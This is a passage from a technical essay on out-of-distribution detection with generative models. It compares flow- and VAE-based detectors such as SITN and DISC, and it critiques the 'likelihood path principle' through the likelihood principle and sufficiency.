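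The average AUROC was 0.826 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and 0.740 with ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance scored slightly higher, at 0.842. Squared error alone reached 0.753 on CIFAR-10, so the other measures add information.

DISC is mainly meant to identify the kind of shift, for example to tell butterflies from photographs with blacked-out pixels. On the CIFAR-10 tests, a small classifier trained on labelled examples of each kind reached 71.3 percent accuracy with DISC's numbers. It reached 70.8 percent with the combined scores of all the rival detectors, so on CIFAR-10 most of the advantage over a single score comes from having several. On ImageNet, accuracy was 62.0 percent with DISC's numbers and 33.7 percent with the rivals' combined scores.

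### Testing the noise behind one image

Bomatter and colleagues (2026) found a way to get a large sample from a single image. Their flow maps an image of 3,072 values back to 3,072 values of noise. If the image came from the model's distribution, these are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, so an ordinary goodness-of-fit test can check them. The method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), uses two statistics:

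- The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far the distribution of the 3,072 values departs from a Gaussian.
- The second statistic measures whether the values are independent. It splits the noise into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean. The result is about 1 for pure noise and higher if a pattern remains.

SITN ranks each statistic against its values on normal images and uses the more extreme rank as its score. It does not use the density, including the stretching term. In the Gaussian example, where the values are already noise, the Anderson–Darling statistic would flag both the input at the centre and the single all-positive input.

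| Normal | Foreign | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |

SITN averaged 0.85 across 19 kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.69 for typicality. Its lowest score was 0.60, for changed contrast, where DoSE and typicality both scored higher.

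Large plain areas of an image stay visible in the noise the flow produces, even for normal CIFAR-10 photographs, so SITN wrongly flags some of these. Le Lan and Dinh's argument about coordinates also applies, because another flow could map the same data to the same Gaussian but send different images to odd-looking noise.

Bomatter and colleagues prove that calibration on normal images limits false alarms, but the guarantee is loose. With 5,000 calibration images and a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it ensures with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 20 percent. The measured rate was close to the target.

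### Significance tests without a rival

Like a density threshold, these methods are classical significance tests. Typicality uses the density as its test statistic, and the others combine the density with another output of the generative model or replace it with one. Their results depend on inputs that the source could have produced but did not. Under the likelihood principle, such inputs are not evidence about θ.

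The two Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions, with spreads of 1 and 0.5, show what this exclusion can miss. An input 37.7 from their common centre has the same density under both, so by the law of likelihood it favours neither. Yet its log density is 21 standard deviations above the average for the wider Gaussian and 33 below the average for the narrower one. A typicality test therefore rejects both models, whereas comparing them with each other could not show that both are wrong.

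The best defence of such tests is therefore that they check whether the model is adequate, which the likelihood principle assumes. This defence suits the goodness-of-fit test that Nalisnick and colleagues describe, which assumes no knowledge of the foreign source. It suits the test by Bergamin and colleagues less well. They first ask whether the trained model is appropriate for the new data, but then assume that the data come from the same family of models and test whether the parameter is still θ₀. The likelihood principle does apply to that test, because it concerns the value of θ.

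Another objection is that a statistic chosen without an alternative in mind has power only by luck, because the best statistic depends on p_out, the distribution of the outliers. The typicality results support this. With the same PixelCNN and threshold, the test flagged every batch of ten digits but only 1 percent of the batches of letters.

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed the test after they had seen SVHN's house numbers get unusually high densities, so they had an alternative in mind, and the test's success against SVHN was not quite luck. Results on pairs that did not inspire the method, such as CIFAR-10 against CelebA, are a better guide to how it would handle an unforeseen source.

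Combining statistics makes detection depend less on luck but weakens the test of each one. Suppose a foreign source shifts one statistic by two standard deviations. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, a test of that statistic alone catches 64 percent of foreign inputs. If the detector instead judges each input by the most extreme of several independent statistics, at the same overall false alarm rate, it catches 53 percent with one irrelevant statistic added and 32 percent with nine. Without some idea of what foreign inputs might look like, there is no basis for deciding which statistics are irrelevant.

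## Can the likelihood principle be extended to the parts of a VAE?

In *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood*, Huang, He and Lui (2024) explicitly derive a detector from the likelihood principle. They propose a "likelihood path principle", which they present as a generalisation of the classical principle, and use it to choose which quantities to compute from a VAE. The detector separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN almost perfectly, but this does not show that the principle justifies the detector.

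### How two terms can cancel

A VAE's lower bound on the log density is a reconstruction term minus a divergence term. Unusual values of the two terms can offset each other and give an ordinary total, as can happen with the two terms of a flow's density. Huang and colleagues call this "arithmetical cancellation". They argue that the decoder's part mostly reflects texture while the encoder's part reflects content, so adding them can hide a difference that either would have shown alone.

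Density of states estimation already avoids this by recording several terms separately. Huang and colleagues object that its developers had no clear rule for choosing the terms. Too few may leave out what matters, and too many make it hard to estimate which combinations are normal. Their own rule is to follow the computation that leads to the density and keep the minimal sufficient statistics of each distribution along the way. A VAE has two such distributions:

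- The encoder turns an image x into a Gaussian over codes, with mean μ_z and spread σ_z.
- The decoder turns a code into a Gaussian over images, with mean μ_x and spread σ_x.

These four lists of numbers are the "likelihood path".

### From four lists to three numbers

The lists are too long for a simple outlier detector, so the method condenses them:

1. Train a VAE on normal images.
2. For each training image, encode x, decode the mean code to get a reconstruction x̂, and compute

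   u = ‖x − x̂‖, v = ‖μ_z(x)‖, w = ‖σ_z(x)‖

3. Fit a simple model of how u, v and w are distributed over the training images. The main version uses COPOD (copula-based outlier detection), which measures how far into the tails a set of values lies.
4. Flag a new image if its three numbers are unusual under that model.

The decoder's spread is left out because VAEs usually keep it fixed. The lengths v and w are proxies for the distance from an image's code to the codes of normal images. Huang and colleagues observed that normal codes lie at roughly the same distance from the origin, like samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian, so a code much nearer to the origin or farther from it is suspicious.

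### Four kinds of foreign image

Foreign images fall into four cases, depending on whether the VAE reconstructs them well and whether their codes mix with normal ones. The table shows which numbers should reveal them:

| | Codes mixed with normal codes | Codes separate from normal codes |
|---|---|---|
| Good reconstruction | neither | the code lengths v and w |
| Poor reconstruction | the reconstruction error u | either |

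The theorem behind the method gives conditions that exclude the top-left case. The main step of its proof uses only distances. Suppose a normal image x and a foreign image y are 10 units apart, and the VAE reconstructs x to within 1 unit. Suppose also that moving a code by 1 unit moves the decoder's output by at most 2 units. If the codes of x and y are 1.5 units apart, their reconstructions are at most 3 units apart. The reconstruction of y is then within 4 units of x, so it is at least 6 units from y. The VAE can reconstruct y well only if y's code is far from x's or the decoder's output changes more steeply.

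The full theorem first sets aside a small share of unusual images from each source so that the rest are at least a distance m apart. It describes the networks by three constants. L limits how steeply the decoder's output changes, while K and k limit how far apart two images with nearby codes can be. With r as the largest reconstruction error on normal images, at least one of two bounds then holds for most pairs of a normal and a foreign image:

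- their codes differ by at least (m − k)/K, or
- the reconstruction error of the foreign image is at least (1 − L/2K)·m − r + kL/2K.

The paper states the first bound for the means and the spreads separately, but its proof establishes it only for the two together.

These bounds are hard to turn into a guarantee for a particular detector. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that K, k and L are difficult to check and say they do not know how to enforce the conditions during training. An encoder always satisfies its condition if k is the greatest possible distance between two images, but the first bound is then zero or negative. The value of m also depends on the foreign source, which is unknown.

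The theorem also concerns the distance between two codes, whereas the detector uses their lengths. Two random codes on a shell in 100 dimensions have the same length but are typically about 1.4 times the shell's radius apart. An appendix tries to address this by assuming that normal codes concentrate near a shell. That assumption is not enough, because the normal codes could all lie on one part of the shell and the foreign codes on the opposite part. The codes would then be far apart, but the detector could not distinguish them by their lengths v and w.

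### Success on house numbers, near chance on similar photographs

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, Huang and colleagues report these AUROCs, some of them taken from earlier papers:

| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 mirrored | CIFAR-10 upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE bound | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood regret | 0.88 | – | – | – |
| Density of states estimation | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
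| Likelihood path, one VAE | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Likelihood path, two VAEs | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

A small VAE thus matched or beat detectors built on larger models. Density of states estimation did best with Glow. A diffusion-based detector in the same comparison scored 0.99 on SVHN and 0.61 on CIFAR-100. But on CIFAR-100 and the flipped photographs, all these methods perform close to chance.

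The two-VAE version follows from the theorem, which favours a long code for the encoder and a short one for the decoder. It takes the reconstruction error from a VAE with at most 5 code values and the code lengths from one with at least 3,096. This helped on upside-down photographs but lowered the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST from 1.00 to 0.95.

The 0.99 is somewhat optimistic because Huang and colleagues trained VAEs with ten different code sizes and reported the best AUROC on the test data, which they describe as the convention. Someone without foreign images could not choose the code size that way. The choice can matter a great deal. The AUROC of v alone, apparently used directly as a score, varied between 0.22 and 0.76 across eight code sizes.

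The AUROC of 0.99 against SVHN also depends on a refinement unrelated to sufficiency. With ordinary lengths, as in the formulas for u, v and w, the AUROC was 0.96, slightly below that of density of states estimation. It reached 0.99 when the researchers replaced each length with two other norms, one sensitive to the number of large entries and the other to the few largest.

### How much does cancellation explain?

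If the two terms cancelled completely, the bound would be about equally high for both sources and its AUROC would be near 0.5. An AUROC of 0.08 means the bound separates house numbers from photographs well, but in the wrong direction. Cancellation therefore cannot be the main reason for the failure on SVHN.

Much of the improvement comes from the last step, which flags values that are unusually low as well as those that are unusually high. Reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of 0.96 once COPOD judged it against its usual values. Huang and colleagues also applied COPOD to the VAE bound, after dividing the foreign images into the four cases:

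| Statistic | Good reconstruction, mixed codes | Good reconstruction, separate codes | Poor reconstruction, mixed codes | Poor reconstruction, separate codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code length v | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Reconstruction error u | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| VAE bound | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| All three numbers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In the first two columns, the bound does better than v but worse than u, as one would expect if adding the terms loses some information. This is reasonable evidence for partial cancellation and a good reason to keep the terms separate, but density of states estimation does so without relying on the likelihood principle.

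The first column is surprising because neither the codes nor the reconstructions should reveal these images. The 0.99 may be partly because the researchers defined "mixed" loosely, by the region between the peaks of the two distributions. They expect detection to become harder with a narrower definition.

### Later detectors

In a later workshop paper, *Inference, Fast and Slow*, Huang, He and Lui (2024) reinterpret the VAE in terms of "fast and slow weights" but still use the likelihood path principle to justify their choice of statistics. Other researchers have not always tested the method. *Resultant* (2024) also develops a detector for VAEs and compares it with likelihood regret, background models, a file compressor and WAIC, but not with the likelihood path method. Bomatter and colleagues (2026) and Barkley and colleagues (2026) also leave the method out of their comparisons.

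Detectors that use learned features have since done far better on similar photographs. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Järve and colleagues obtained 0.869 with a diffusion density on classifier features, and Barkley and colleagues obtained 0.923 with the Mahalanobis distance on features from the medium-sized DINOv3. The Mahalanobis detector also scored 0.990 against SVHN, the same as the likelihood path. But unlike the VAE, these encoders had learned from labels or from many more images.

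Huang and colleagues expected better results from applying their principle to Glow or diffusion models, but left this to future work. This may not be easy, since density of states estimation lost much of its advantage on Bomatter and colleagues' continuous flow.

### Sufficient for which parameter?

Huang and colleagues argue that the encoder's and decoder's outputs are minimal sufficient statistics, so by the likelihood principle these outputs contain all the information needed to screen an image. But a statistic is sufficient for a particular parameter, and it is unclear which one they mean. It cannot be θ, the weights of the VAE, because training has already fixed them. μ_z and σ_z are the parameters of the encoder's Gaussian, not statistics for it. A sufficient statistic for that Gaussian would summarise codes drawn from it.

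The claim makes most sense if the unknown parameter is the code z that produced the image. If the encoder's Gaussian equals the model's true posterior over codes, Bayes's rule gives

p(x|z) = [q(z|x) / p(z)] · p(x|θ)

The factor in brackets depends on x only through μ_z(x) and σ_z(x), and the last factor does not contain z. This is the factorisation that defines sufficiency, with p(x|θ) in the role of h(x). The encoder's outputs therefore contain all the evidence about z, but only if the decoder produced x from some code, which is the assumption a detector has to test.

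For example, suppose z is a single number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an "image" has two values. The first, x₁, is z plus noise, and the second, x₂, is noise alone. Both noises have standard deviation 1. The exact encoder then gives z a mean of x₁/2 and a variance of 1/2, whatever x₂ is.

| | x = (1, 0) | x = (1, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean code | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the code | 0.5 | 0.5 |
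| Decoder's mean | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Decoder's standard deviation | 1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error u | 0.5 | 8.0 |

The whole likelihood path is the same for both inputs, even though a second value of 8 is practically impossible under the model. As with the shop whose ten customers all came in one hour, a sufficient statistic discards the part of the data that doesn't fit the model.

The detector would catch (1, 8) because u compares the reconstruction with x. The paper introduces u as a normalised version of the decoder's mean, but u contains information that the mean lacks. Up to constants, −u² is the log density of x under the decoder's Gaussian for one fixed code, so u ranks inputs by their density. Ranking inputs this way is a sensible check on the model, but it contradicts the claim that the four lists are sufficient for screening.

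Condensing the lists into u, v and w creates the opposite problem, because a code's length does not preserve its direction. The decoder can produce entirely different images from two codes of equal length, so v and w are not sufficient for z even when μ_z and σ_z are. An experiment in the paper also suggests that good results don't require sufficiency. When Huang and colleagues replaced the Gaussian decoder with one that outputs a probability for each pixel level, the detector worked about as well, though they acknowledge that this change may violate their argument about sufficient statistics.

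Their claim to generalise the classical principle also depends on using "likelihood" in two senses. They call p(x|θ) a special case of the likelihood path because it uses only the end of the path. But the classical principle is about how p(x|θ) changes with θ for a fixed input, and the detector never changes θ.

A test in the paper's appendix is closer to the classical principle. It compares the probability of x under its own code with its probability under the code of the normal image that suits x best. Both probabilities are for the same input, so their ratio is a genuine likelihood ratio between codes. But in the two-value example, the probability of x₂ does not depend on the code, so it cancels, and the ratio is the same for (1, 0) and (1, 8).
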